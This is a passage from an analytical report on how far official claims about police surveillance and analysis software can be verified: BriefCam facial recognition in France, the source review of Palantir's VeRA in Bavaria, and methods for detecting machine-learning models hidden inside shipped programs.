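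CNIL did not accept the unit's description either. It cites an annex, supplied after the visit, that seems to confirm a facial recognition search for a person in a criminal investigation, and it concludes that the use was illegal. The annex is dated 10 January 2023 in the notice, about six months before the riots. This may be a misprint for January 2024, when the inspectors were collecting documents, but the notice does not settle the question. If the date is correct, the annex describes an earlier search, and "once" is wrong.

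The unit's description also affects how to read the ministry's count, because an officer who thinks of the function as appearance matching can honestly say he has never used facial recognition.

The claim that nobody asked for the update is plausible. Duthe and colleagues found that the police and gendarmerie had bought most of their licences before the function existed, and that the vendor did not particularly draw users' attention to it. They date the function to version 5.3, in November 2018. But the vendor's public release notes listed facial recognition under version 5.2, in April 2018, so the ministry could have found out by reading them, though nobody was responsible for doing so. Local services had bought BriefCam on their own initiative, one of them after seeing it at a trade fair, and neither force had a lawyer assess it first. For most licences, a legal check at the time of purchase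 would have missed the function unless somebody repeated the check for every update.

### One admitted use out of 563

Duthe and colleagues count 28 working BriefCam licences in the police and 39 in the gendarmerie, a total of 67. Facial recognition came with 29 of them, which they give as 43% of the total. That percentage fits 67, so the total of 57 in their summary is probably a mistake. Some of the 29 ran on computers without the graphics card that facial recognition needs.

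The services declared 563 uses of BriefCam, one of which involved facial recognition. In that case, investigators loaded photos, some from the criminal records database, of people they suspected of taking part in the riots. The software found some of these people in the footage. Further inquiries cleared them, and nobody was arrested as a result.

Duthe and colleagues acknowledge that the total of 563 is a minimum, and it is based largely on officers' memories. The police figure of 177 covers 2015 to 2023, but the gendarmerie's 386 covers only 2022 and 2023. The gendarmerie had the function on some machines during the three years before that, but it has no count for those years.

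The inspectors say they became certain that the services had answered in good faith. They had little other evidence, since according to the vendor the log does not record which functions a user activates. Court files don't show this either, because investigators put the original footage in the file and never mentioned BriefCam. A judge or defence lawyer would therefore not have known about it.

There are decent reasons to think the police rarely used facial recognition. Robbers cover their faces, street cameras often produce poor images, and the police used each licence only five or six times in eight years. However, an officer who admitted to an illegal search could expect trouble, as could an employer who ticks the automation box on a New York layoff notice. It seems that facial recognition was not routine, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was used only once.

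### What a log in Normandy recorded

The inspectors may have given up on the logs too early. On 6 and 7 December 2023 the security consultancy CNPP examined a BriefCam system belonging to Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities in Normandy. A court had ordered the group to delete the data it had collected with BriefCam, and the group wanted evidence that it had not used facial recognition. The results are in CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*.

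The auditor first confirmed that the function was off. Its menu was missing, its three background services had stopped, and three settings differed from their defaults. He then searched the log for the words "Face watch list", because a user has to load a photo into such a list before searching for a face. He found two entries, which recorded that an account shared by the IT department had created a list on 28 February 2023 at 16:20:10.8 and deleted it 7.9 seconds later. The folder for photos of wanted faces was empty.

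So this log did contain a trace of facial recognition, despite what the vendor told the inspectors. The vendor's statement could still be true if the log records the list of faces but not the search itself, and older versions may record less. But somebody should have searched the logs of the 29 police and gendarmerie licences for the same words. In December 2023, those logs would have covered the previous year. If the only entries had been from the summer, the ministry would have had good evidence for its claim about that year, but none for 2018 to 2022.

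CNPP concludes that the municipalities did not actively use facial recognition in the previous 365 days. That is probably right, since eight seconds looks like a technician trying a menu. But the evidence has weaknesses:

- Two accounts could edit the database that held the log, and their passwords appeared in another log on the server. Anyone who found them could have deleted an entry.
- The shared account does not identify a person.
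- The function was presumably on in February, since the menu for face lists disappears when it is off. CNPP gives no date for when somebody switched it off.

Evidence handling was much better here than at the gendarmerie unit. A judicial officer watched the servers restart, photographed the log entries, and then took custody of the hard disks. The municipalities can't alter those disks now, and another expert could repeat the search.

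### Forbidding, disabling and removing

The ministry's main evidence of prevention was an instruction of 6 February 2023, in which the head of the national police reminded services that facial recognition was forbidden. The instruction shows what officers were told to do. The gendarmerie sent no such reminder, and the only admitted use of facial recognition took place there a few months later.

CNIL found that the ministry had used video-analysis software for years without sending it the required declarations and impact assessments. It also found two breaches involving facial recognition: the search in summer 2023, and the ministry's failure to take measures to prevent the use of a function that was on by default. The second finding is more useful to a regulator because it doesn't depend on proving what officers did. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a function is available.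 When CNIL issued its notice, functions resembling biometric processing were still available in other services of the ministry.

CNIL ordered the ministry to prevent the use of facial recognition and suggested three ways to do it. An administrator could disable the function so that ordinary users can't reach it, and the software could alert the ministry if anyone turned the function back on. Ideally, the ministry would use a version of the software without the function.

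Disabling the function is the weakest of these options. Duthe and colleagues note that most users of BriefCam were also its administrators, so they could often turn the function back on themselves. The alert is meant to deal with this, but the police run BriefCam on dedicated computers with no internet connection, so it would need an internal police network or someone who regularly collects a record from each machine.

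A version that really lacked the function would avoid most of these problems. In December 2023 BriefCam announced a release that excludes facial recognition from both the interface and the algorithms. The ministry later said the manufacturer had committed to blocking the module in the French version, but a blocked module may still be on the disk, where a new licence key might unlock it. An auditor could compare the files of the French and ordinary versions to see whether the face model is missing from the French one. A review of the source code, such as Bavaria obtained for Palantir's police software, could be more thorough. Either check would have to be repeated after each update.

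### What a log would have to record

To support a claim that nobody has used a function, a log needs to cover the whole period in which the function was available. For BriefCam that began in 2018, so even a complete copy of every log on the day Disclose published would have covered only about a fifth of it. The log would also have to record:

- every search with the function, including the user, the time, the case number and a hash of the photo;
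- every change to the settings that turn the function on or off;
- every update, with the version number;
- every start and stop of the log itself, with numbered entries so that gaps are visible.

A longer-lived log could have helped. Duthe and colleagues suggest otherwise, because French law requires personal data revealed by such software to be erased when the case closes, and after three years at most. But three years is three times the log's default life, and an entry can record that an officer ran a search without recording whom he found.

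The people whose conduct is in question should not hold the only copy. One solution is to chain the entries together. For each new entry $e_i$, the software computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ denotes concatenation. If an officer deletes an entry from February, every later hash changes. If CNIL received the latest hash from each computer once a month, it would learn nothing about any investigation, but at an inspection it could tell whether anyone had altered entries made before the last hash was sent. An officer could still remove an entry made since then, or process the footage on another computer.

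Court files could provide a second record of BriefCam's use. In 2023 the ministry accepted that the software is covered by a 2012 decree, under which a magistrate normally has to authorise use in each case and investigators must mention it in the case file. If the ministry had applied these rules from the start, an inspector could have compared the authorisations with the log, and any search without a matching case would have needed an explanation.

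### Since the notice

CNIL gave the ministry two months to comply with the notice and does not appear to have announced the outcome. If the ministry complied, CNIL would close the case by letter. The latest official account is the minister's June 2025 answer to a written question from a member of parliament, Saintoul, in *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*. The gendarmerie had declared BriefCam to CNIL in October 2024 but had not reinstalled it. A small number of police services still used it, and only individually authorised officers had access. The minister repeated the figure of one illegal use in nearly 600 and gave no new evidence.

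The ministry is developing a replacement, Système V, without facial recognition. That could change. Duthe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ministry was working towards legal use of facial recognition in this type of software.

BriefCam's sales director told Disclose that more than a hundred French towns had the software. CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) reports on inspections of eight municipalities that used this type of technology. CNIL found no use of facial recognition in any of them, but it put six on notice for other breaches. Some were using cameras to detect offences such as illegal parking automatically, which is generally forbidden. Even if CNIL had chosen the eight at random and could not have missed any use, up to 31% of such towns could still have used facial recognition, at 95% confidence. CNIL's statement doesn't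 describe how the inspectors looked, or how far back the towns' logs went.

Officers' phones have had facial matching software since January 2022. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that the number of illegal uses of the database can't be established there either.

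## Palantir in Bavaria: what a source code review established

CNIL wanted the French police to use a version of BriefCam without facial recognition. One way to check such a version is to read its source code, but few buyers of closed-source software get to do that. Bavaria obtained such a review in 2022, when the American company Palantir let a German research institute examine the complete source code of Gotham, its software for police and intelligence agencies. The Bavarian police call their version VeRA and use it to search several police databases at once and see how people, places and cases are connected. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper, the data cover witnesses as well as suspects.

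Bavaria's government says that VeRA uses no machine learning and that the review found the software secure. The reported security finding makes the claim about machine learning somewhat more credible, but the institute was looking for security flaws.

### Why it matters whether the software learns

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on automated data analysis by the police in Hesse, the first state to buy Gotham, and in Hamburg. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) explains that the court voided Hamburg's law and found Hesse's incompatible with the constitution. The court told legislators to keep the intrusion on people's rights proportionate, but it did not reject the technique altogether.

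How serious the intrusion is depends partly on the method of analysis, and the court singled out systems that learn. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini, 2025), a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's police law, presents the court's reasoning that such systems can move further from their original programming as they learn, and that their results become harder to trace. A more intrusive method needs a stronger justification, such as a concrete danger to someone's life. A state can therefore more easily defend using software for lesser purposes if the software does not learn. Bavaria's law, for example, allows VeRA for some threats to property.

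Bavaria wrote that law, Article 61a of its Police Tasks Act, after the judgment, and it took effect in August 2024. Paragraph 5 of *Art. 61a Besondere technische Mittel zur anlassbezogenen Zusammenführung von Daten* lists three things that are "nicht zulässig" (not permitted). The second is "eine Verwendung selbstlernender Systeme" (a use of self-learning systems), and the other two are fully automated decisions and direct automated matching with personal data from public networks. The article does not define "self-learning" and mentions neither AI nor machine learning.

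Moini argues that if Palantir trained a model on old case files and froze its parameters before shipping it to Munich, the ban would not cover it, because the ban only prohibits software from continuing to learn while the police use it. Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, said much the same at a parliamentary hearing in May 2024, though Moini cites a law journal article by Benamor that disagrees. The purpose of the ban supports a broad reading, since nobody programmed the patterns in a frozen model either. But "self-learning" is an odd description of software that no longer learns, so a police force that wanted to use a frozen model would have a reasonable argument that the ban allows it.

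Other states draw the line differently or less clearly. The CCC, a German hackers' association, objects that the terms in Hesse's revised law could cover anything from simple queries to opaque self-learning systems. Baden-Württemberg's government bill, *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), describes its aim as opening up existing police data through search functions. The state's interior ministry cites its contract with Palantir as evidence of the absence of AI.

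### The ministry's claim

Two Green members of Bavaria's state parliament, Adjei and Schulze (2022), asked the interior ministry in *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem* to what extent VeRA used machine learning. The ministry replied that "VeRA itself offers no machine learning methods." It added that the software combines records purely by rules and produces no probabilities or hypotheses of its own, and that police analysts set all the rules and parameters.

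This is more specific than "no AI", and an auditor could test it. Two records might have the same date of birth, but one is for "Mohamed Alsayed" and the other for "Muhammad Al-Sayed". An analyst might write a rule that treats them as one person if the names differ by at most four characters. Or Palantir might have fitted a matching formula to thousands of record pairs that people had labelled, and left the analyst to choose only the cut-off. The screen could look the same either way, but the fitted formula contains learned parameters. If the ministry's answer is right, the software has no such formula.

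The ministry can't have based this answer on the code review, because it replied in May 2022 and the police commissioned the review in June. The information presumably came from Palantir or the tender documents. Adjei and Schulze had also asked how VeRA differed from Gotham. The ministry said that the product it had bought was Gotham and didn't list any differences.

Moini cites Palantir's advertising slogan for Gotham, "AI-driven combat superiority", as evidence that VeRA contains AI. A slogan for military customers is weak evidence of what a German police force has installed. Moini's other source is an online article that says Gotham uses machine learning, and the link to it ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

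In 2025 the ministry told parliament that VeRA is not an AI-supported application and that the risks of bias could therefore be excluded. But VeRA's results could be biased even if it contains no model. If the police stop young men in one district ten times as often as in another, men from the first district will appear in the databases far more often, and a plain search will find them far more often. Moini notes that the Constitutional Court also saw risks in complex systems that do not learn, because people may struggle to follow how such systems reach a result.

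The official statements use four different terms, and they don't exclude the same things:

| Wording | Where it comes from | Does it exclude a frozen, trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of "self-learning systems" | Bavaria's Article 61a | Disputed |
| "Offers no machine learning methods" | Bavarian ministry, 2022 | Probably, though "offers" might refer only to tools for users |
| Not an AI-supported application | Bavarian ministry, 2025 | Yes, on most definitions of AI |
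| Using AI is "grundsätzlich" impossible | Baden-Württemberg's ministry, 2025 | As a rule |

In German legal and official usage, "grundsätzlich" often means that a rule holds but may have exceptions. Baden-Württemberg's ministry used the word to describe the products in its contract, Gotham and a restricted version of Foundry, another Palantir program. It is unclear from the statement whether the AI functions are missing from the installed files or present but locked, as with a vendor's unlicensed fraud module.

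### What the reviewers looked for

When Palantir won the contract in March 2022, the interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised in a state press release, *Herrmann* (2022), that the software and its source code would be fully checked before the software was introduced. The police gave the job to the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT), part of a large German research organisation. The review cost 430,000 euros, about 1.7% of the roughly 25 million euros Bavaria expected to pay Palantir over five years.

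The fullest public account of the Bavarian review comes from the interior ministry of neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, which described it in reply to Goll (2025), *Palantir Gotham*, a request asking how the ministry would prevent data leaks after updates. The institute's task was to look for vulnerabilities, so that the police could rule out security holes and data leaks. Palantir gave it the complete source code of the then current version and access to a development environment. The reviewers read code by hand, ran automatic code scanners, analysed weaknesses and carried out penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system. They also considered how the police would handle updates.

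The reviewers found no function that would let data leave the system improperly or let anyone in without authorisation. According to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), parliament was to hear the result on 8 March 2023. The report does not seem to be public, so outsiders have to rely on what ministers say about it.

The claims in those summaries have become stronger over time. In the press release *Herrmann* (2025), the minister says the institute proved that IT security and data protection are fully ensured. A search that found no back door is good evidence that there was no obvious one, but it can't prove that there was none. Source code also can't show that officers respect data protection, since that depends on whom they search for and why.

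The result is very weak evidence about whether the software contains machine learning. A reviewer checking for leaks and back doors looks for unexplained network connections, hidden accounts, built-in passwords, and places where a malicious input could take control of the program. A trained model for matching names involves none of these. It takes in two names and returns a number, entirely inside the system. The reviewers could have come across such models and still truthfully reported that they had found no problem.

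Yet they had nearly everything they needed to answer the other question. With the full source code, they could have

- searched it for machine learning libraries and for code that loads a model file,
- asked Palantir to explain every large file of numbers in the finished product,
- traced the rules for matching and ranking records back to whoever chose the numbers in them, and
- listed the points where Gotham can connect to a model that the customer installs separately.

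Most of this would have taken little extra work for people already reading the code. The third task is the hardest, because the reviewers would also have needed Palantir's development records. A source code archive may leave out the learned parameters, which developers often store separately, but it should still contain the code that loads and runs them.

The public accounts of the review mention no finding on whether VeRA contained any models. The institute may have noticed whether it did, and may even have reported it. If so, the ministry would have had an obvious reason to quote the report in 2025, when it told parliament that VeRA was not an AI application.

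### Whether the police run the code that Fraunhofer read

The police run the compiled program, not its source code. Adjei and Schulze asked how Bavaria would check that the installed program was built from exactly the source code the institute had reviewed. Without such a check, Palantir could in theory show the reviewers one version and deliver another.

The ministry replied that this was mainly a matter for the reviewers. It said they would look into testing the installed software in a laboratory, and that the continuing checks would include the installation. A laboratory test helps because it examines the program and not just its source, but a tester can't try every input. A better method is to compile the reviewed code and compare the result with the installed files, as gambling regulators compare a slot machine's software with the approved version. The institute's access to a development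 environment might have made this possible, but it is unclear from public accounts whether it made the comparison.

Deliberate substitution seems unlikely, because Palantir would have risked a contract worth millions and its business with other German police forces. An innocent difference is easier to imagine, such as an extra component that the installer adds or a setting that turns on a function the reviewers saw switched off.

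### After the first update

Even a perfect match would have held only until the next update. According to the Bavarian parliament, the police began testing VeRA without real data in November 2022 and added real data in March 2023, after the code review had ended. Palantir delivers updates about once a month. At that rate, VeRA had received around 17 updates since the review by the time Article 61a took effect in August 2024, and around 45 by December 2026.

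If each update had a 2% chance of introducing a learned component, the chance that none of the 45 had done so would be

$$0.98^{45} \approx 40\%$$

The 2% is only an illustration, but it may be too low for Palantir. In April 2023, weeks after the review ended, the company announced its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects large language models to its other products. Bavaria may not have received any of it, but the review covered a version from before the announcement, so we can't use it to determine what Palantir has added to Gotham since.

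Adjei and Schulze also asked whether an independent institute would check the complete code again after each update. The ministry said that the contract let the state review the code at regular intervals, and that further checks would depend on the results of the first one. Making later checks depend on the first is a reasonable way to decide whether Palantir is a trustworthy supplier, but it works badly for verifying that the software contains no machine learning, because a clean first result becomes a reason not to check later versions.

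Baden-Württemberg's ministry says that special tools check each update for back doors and security holes. These checks are worthwhile, but they cover the same problems as the original review, so they could miss a newly added machine learning model. The ministry also cites the Bavarian review in support of its own system, although it signed its contract in March 2025, two years and roughly 24 updates after the review.

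Repeating the whole review every month would cost about 5.2 million euros a year, slightly more than Bavaria pays Palantir. Comparing each version with the last would be much cheaper. If the police kept a copy of every update, an inspector could use file hashes to find which files had changed. For those files, Palantir could provide the source code changes and a list of any models, with the origin of each.

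### What an isolated data centre can show

The ministry responds to worries about updates by saying that VeRA runs in an isolated data centre. Herrmann said in 2025 that the state criminal police operate it themselves, and that there is no physical or technical way to reach it from outside. Palantir's technicians work only on police premises, with police staff beside them, and remote maintenance is excluded.

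If the isolation is this strict, it is good evidence that VeRA doesn't use AI hosted elsewhere. The software couldn't send a case file to a language model on Palantir's or anyone else's servers, because the request would never leave the building. Ruling this out is useful because many software companies now add AI to their products through such calls. The police could prove the isolation to an auditor fairly easily by showing her the firewall's rules and connection logs and letting her try to reach an outside address from the VeRA servers.

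Updates still have to be brought into the isolated data centre. A technician may carry one in on a disk, and the officer who watches her install it can't see whether one of its thousands of files contains a trained model. Once installed, the model would run without any outside connection. The police also can't tell from the data centre's isolation whether the version they bought in 2022 already contained a model.

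But the isolation limits what such a model could do. A large language model needs either powerful graphics processors or enough memory to run on ordinary processors, so an inspector could rule one out by checking that the servers have neither. However, a model that matches names or ranks search results can run on almost any server, and a scorecard needs no more computing power than a calculator has.

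Machine learning can also enter through the data. The ministry told Adjei and Schulze that officers can query other registers from VeRA, such as those for vehicles, weapons and foreign nationals, and can import material by hand, including extracts from the forensic examination of computers and phones. If a forensics unit had used image-recognition software to pick 200 photos out of 80,000, and an officer then imported those 200, a model would have influenced what VeRA showed. The ministry's statement about "VeRA itself" would still be true, but the decision pipeline would contain machine learning.

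Isolation makes changes to VeRA easier to check. An ordinary internet service can change at any time without the customer noticing, whereas VeRA changes only when somebody brings in an update. Each update is a fixed set of files that the police could inspect before installing it, so Bavaria already has a good opportunity to check for models and would only have to start doing so.

Under Article 61a, the software may display only hits that match the search parameters, and the police must log how they proceed. An inspector could therefore also take a few hundred logged searches, run each as a plain database query on a copy of the data from that day, and compare the hits. If a person appeared in VeRA's results but not in those of the plain query, the inspector would need to find out why. The cause might be a rule that tolerates misspellings or a learned measure of similarity.

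### The constitutional complaint

In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties group whose lawyer is Moini, filed its complaint on behalf of eight people. The Chaos Computer Club supports the complaint, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. Much of the complaint concerns matters other than AI, including the use of data about witnesses and victims, the use of VeRA to protect mere property, and the lack of regular outside checks.

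Moini accepts that the ban on self-learning systems reduces the intrusion somewhat, because the software may not continue learning from police data. But he objects that the law does not restrict the police to programs whose rules people wrote and can follow. In its explanation of the bill, the government says that officers, not software, must assess the facts of a case under Article 61a using their own judgment, and that the limits on method bring the new powers closer to an ordinary comparison of data. Moini replies that the text of the law does not contain these limits. He has a strong point on frozen models, since the legislature could have settled the matter by banning learned parameters as well as continued learning.

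The complaint challenges the law, so the court can decide the case on what the law permits, without finding out what is in VeRA. The ruling won't show whether VeRA contains a model, whichever side wins.

Whether VeRA is AI may matter more directly under European law. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. The ministry says that VeRA is not an AI application, which is wrong if VeRA is one of those tools. If VeRA works only by rules that people wrote, it falls outside the Act's definition. Somebody would have to examine the code to find out. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds a constitutional reason to examine it, since ministers can't properly answer to parliament for software whose workings they don't know.

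The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the Bavarian complaint by early December 2026. Complaints against the laws in Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia were already before it when Moini filed his. Meanwhile, Bavaria is keeping VeRA. The contract runs until April 2027, and the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that in September the ministry thought it would need a one-year extension, until a German or European product is available. North Rhine-Westphalia has already chosen such a product, Lens, from the Munich company Celonis. The Fraunhofer review does not cover Lens, so any claim that Lens contains no machine learning will need separate evidence.

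## Phone apps and office software: finding models in shipped programs

Palantir let a research institute read Gotham's source code, but most vendors would refuse. An examiner usually has only what the customer has, such as an app from a store or an installer for an office computer. A compiler has turned the source code into processor instructions and discarded most of the names and comments that explained it. But a neural network usually needs a library to run it, many numbers and a lot of arithmetic, and these leave traces in the shipped program.

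Suppose the city benefits office gives an examiner its housing-allowance program and asks whether it contains a model. She can look for five signs, but ordinary software can produce each of them too:

| Sign | What she might see | Ordinary software with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Known library | A file such as onnxruntime.dll, or a telltale function name inside another file | A program that includes the library but never uses it |
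| Model file | A name ending in .onnx, .tflite or .pb | Other data in a general-purpose format, such as .pb |
| Large array of numbers | Megabytes of decimal values, many of them close to zero | Maps, sound recordings, scientific tables |
| Repeated multiplication | Loops within loops that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results | Photo filters, 3D graphics, video compression |
| Traffic to a model service | Requests to a company that sells access to models | File storage or maps from the same company |

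Machine-learning libraries are the easiest to search for, because a compiled program still contains some readable text. In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) noticed that Android libraries built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, always contained the text "TF_AllocateTensor". More general search terms catch obscure libraries but also cause false alarms. For example, the tool from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) can search for "CNN", which can mean either a kind of neural network or the news channel. A program that uses machine learning may also have no such library in its package, because Windows and Android can both supply one.

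File names are less reliable. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 machine-learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common ending for a model file was the uninformative ".bin".

Many developers encrypt their models to stop competitors from copying them, and an encrypted file looks like random bytes. Sun and colleagues measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

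Here $p_i$ is the share of the file's bytes with value $i$, and the maximum score is 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the tool treated anything above 7.99 as encrypted. Compressed files also score high, so the tool ruled those out first. A high score shows that a file is probably encrypted, but not what is in it. To find out, Sun and colleagues ran some of the apps and copied each model from memory after the app had decrypted it. This worked for about two thirds of the protected apps. Some loan apps loaded their models only after the user registered with a phone number and a bank account. The benefits office's examiner would likewise have to put realistic applications through the whole program, because otherwise the program might never load the model.

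### Scans of Android apps

Xu and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all, and searched them for text and class names from 16 machine-learning frameworks. In September 2018 they found deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in 211 apps, or 1.3%, up from 166 three months earlier. Of the 211, 34 used none of the listed frameworks, and the researchers found these by searching for general terms such as "convolution" and then examining the code by hand. They acknowledge that their tool misses apps without any telltale text and counts apps that include a framework but never use it.

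Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, using file names, folder names and file sizes as well as keywords. They found machine learning on the device in 1,468 apps, or 3.14%. On Google Play the share was 1.4%, almost the same as in the earlier scan, so the higher overall share came from the Chinese stores and isn't evidence that machine learning had spread.

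They also tested their tool on 219 apps known to use machine learning, and it missed 30, or 13.7%. (The paper gives 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps in the test, including the half that had no machine learning.) The missed apps all used frameworks that weren't on the keyword list. Of 100 apps that the tool flagged in the main scan, three had no machine learning.

Even a perfect search of the app packages would have missed many apps whose models were stored elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that sent data to models run by Google, Amazon or Baidu, and 1,159 of these had no model on the device. The researchers could count these apps only because the three companies supply libraries with distinctive names. An app that sends data to a model on its developer's own server need not contain such a library. Another 109 apps had a machine-learning library but no model file, presumably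 because they downloaded the model later.

These percentages are old, and the share of apps with machine learning is surely much higher today. The miss rate is more useful to an examiner, because keyword lists still go out of date in the same way.

A language model can partly solve that problem by recognising names that nobody put on a list. In *LLMAID*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) extracted package names, file names and web addresses from Android apps and asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, what each one was for. Their tool identified 242% more AI apps than the best rule-based tool, which had earlier found 56,682 among 7.3 million apps. They report that it detected over 90% of AI components, but they measured this on apps that the rule-based tool had already identified, so the rate for well-hidden models could be much lower.

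The 3,819 newer apps in the scan seem to come from a collection chosen because the store descriptions advertised AI. The tool counted 1,366 AI apps, so it found AI in at most 36% of the newer ones. Some of the other developers may have been exaggerating, but others probably ran their models on a server, where the tool couldn't detect them.

### Recovering a network from machine code

Some developers compile a neural network directly into the program. There may then be no separate model file and no recognisable library, so the examiner has to look at the arithmetic. A common step in image recognition slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture. For each position $(i, j)$ the program computes

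$$\text{output}_{i,j} = \sum_{u}\sum_{v} \text{input}_{i+u,\,j+v} \times \text{filter}_{u,v}$$

A filter of 2 by 2 pixels fits over a picture of 3 by 3 pixels in four positions, and each position takes four multiplications. In the compiled program, this calculation appears as four nested loops around a multiplication and an addition. The same code blurs a photo if a programmer sets all four filter values to ¼, so an examiner can't tell from the loops whether anyone trained the filter. A large network is easier to recognise because it has many such steps in a row and far more numbers than anyone would choose by hand.

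*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that first lists every function that contains nested loops or calls a standard mathematical routine. It then looks for the function that calls the most of these, since a network needs a function to run its steps in order. Next it works out a formula for each step, compares it with formulas for known types of network layer, and reads the parameters from memory. Wu and colleagues recovered networks from programs for three kinds of processor. When they recompiled the recovered networks, the new programs classified samples exactly as the originals did.

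BTD, a tool for ordinary PC processors, works on larger networks. In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used it on 65 programs and recovered more than 100 million parameters from one network, with an error rate below 0.1%. BTD has to run the program, but any valid input will do, even a meaningless picture, because every input passes through the whole network. This makes networks easier to study than most software, where a test covers only the branches it reaches.

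Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) later found in *NeuroDeX* that, for one compiler, 57.9% of the examples used to train BTD were also in its test set. When they separated the two sets, BTD made many more mistakes in recognising layers, especially with compiler versions it hadn't seen. Their own tool, which uses a language model to read the code and also monitors the program as it runs, identified about 98 to 99% of layers correctly, depending on the compiler. They also tried to classify layers by their proportions of additions, multiplications and other operations, but the types overlapped too much, so counting multiplications is a poor way to identify layers even in a known network.

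All three tools start from programs already known to contain a compiled network. The tools' accuracy therefore shows how well an examiner could describe a network she had already found, but not how often the tools would find one in an unfamiliar office program or mistake a photo filter for one.

### AI agents as examiners

An AI agent could do much of this work by unpacking a program, reading the recovered code and investigating anything odd. Researchers are starting to measure how good agents are at reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with people, and *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents. According to *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), language models are already commonly used to analyze other software, but their use on phone app code is still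 limited.

*RelicBOM* (2026) addresses the problem that caused the 30 Android apps to be missed. Existing tools depend on reference lists, but RelicBOM tries to identify components of compiled Linux programs that appear on no list. This could help an examiner find an obscure machine-learning library, although the tool looks for components of every kind.

An examiner should check an agent's account against the original program. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI tools that reconstruct source code, warns that they can write code that looks flawless but behaves slightly differently from the original. They are also good at inventing natural names for functions. If a tool names a table of fitted points "apply_income_bands", the examiner may take it for a table from the housing regulation, even though the name is the AI's guess and not evidence of where the points came from.

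### How a user identified Cursor's model

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 behind Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, within hours of its launch. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages along and lets its owner read them. One of the requests contained the model's identifier.

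eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to one of Cursor's executives, about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. An outsider couldn't check either figure from the traffic.

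Network traffic was excellent evidence here because the request happened to name the model. The destination of the traffic would have been much less helpful. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks is American, so an examiner who searched the connection logs for Chinese addresses would probably have found none. (In November, as Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports, Cursor's maker told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.)

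Everyone knew that Cursor used AI, and the only question was which model. At the benefits office, a proxy could reveal requests that the office's own computers send to a model service, but not requests that the vendor's server sends. Even if the examiner finds no traffic to a model service in a week, the program might still contact one at the end of the month, when it runs its fraud checks.

### What a clean scan is worth

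Suppose that one product in five hides a model, and that a scan finds 90% of them with no false alarms. Of 1,000 products, 200 hide a model. The scan finds 180 and misses 20, so 820 products get a clean result, and 20 of those 820 contain a model. A clean result has lowered the chance from 20% to about 2.4%. In general, if $p$ is the share of products that hide a model and $d$ the share of those that the scan detects, then

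$$P(\text{model} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The result depends heavily on $d$:

| Detection rate | Models missed | Clean results | Chance of a model after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 86.3%, as in Sun and colleagues' test | 27 | 827 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

A scan that can't detect the kind of model in question leaves the examiner where she started, however long it takes.

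The chance that a model remains after a clean scan also depends on how many products hide one to begin with. If half of all products did, a product that passed the 90% scan would still have a 9% chance of hiding a model. False alarms would barely change these numbers, because they affect what the examiner should conclude from a hit, and she can investigate a hit by opening the file.

Applying one detection rate to every kind of model is a mistake. Suppose that 100 of the 200 hidden models are neural networks and the rest are small fitted formulas, and that the scan finds 90% of the networks and none of the formulas. Then 910 products get a clean result, but 110 of them (12%) contain a model, and 100 of those models are formulas. A perfect detector of neural networks would lower the 12% only to 11%.

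The published detection rates also come from programs whose makers were not trying to hide their models. Where makers might deliberately hide a model, finding none would be weaker evidence that the program doesn't contain one.

### Why small formulas escape

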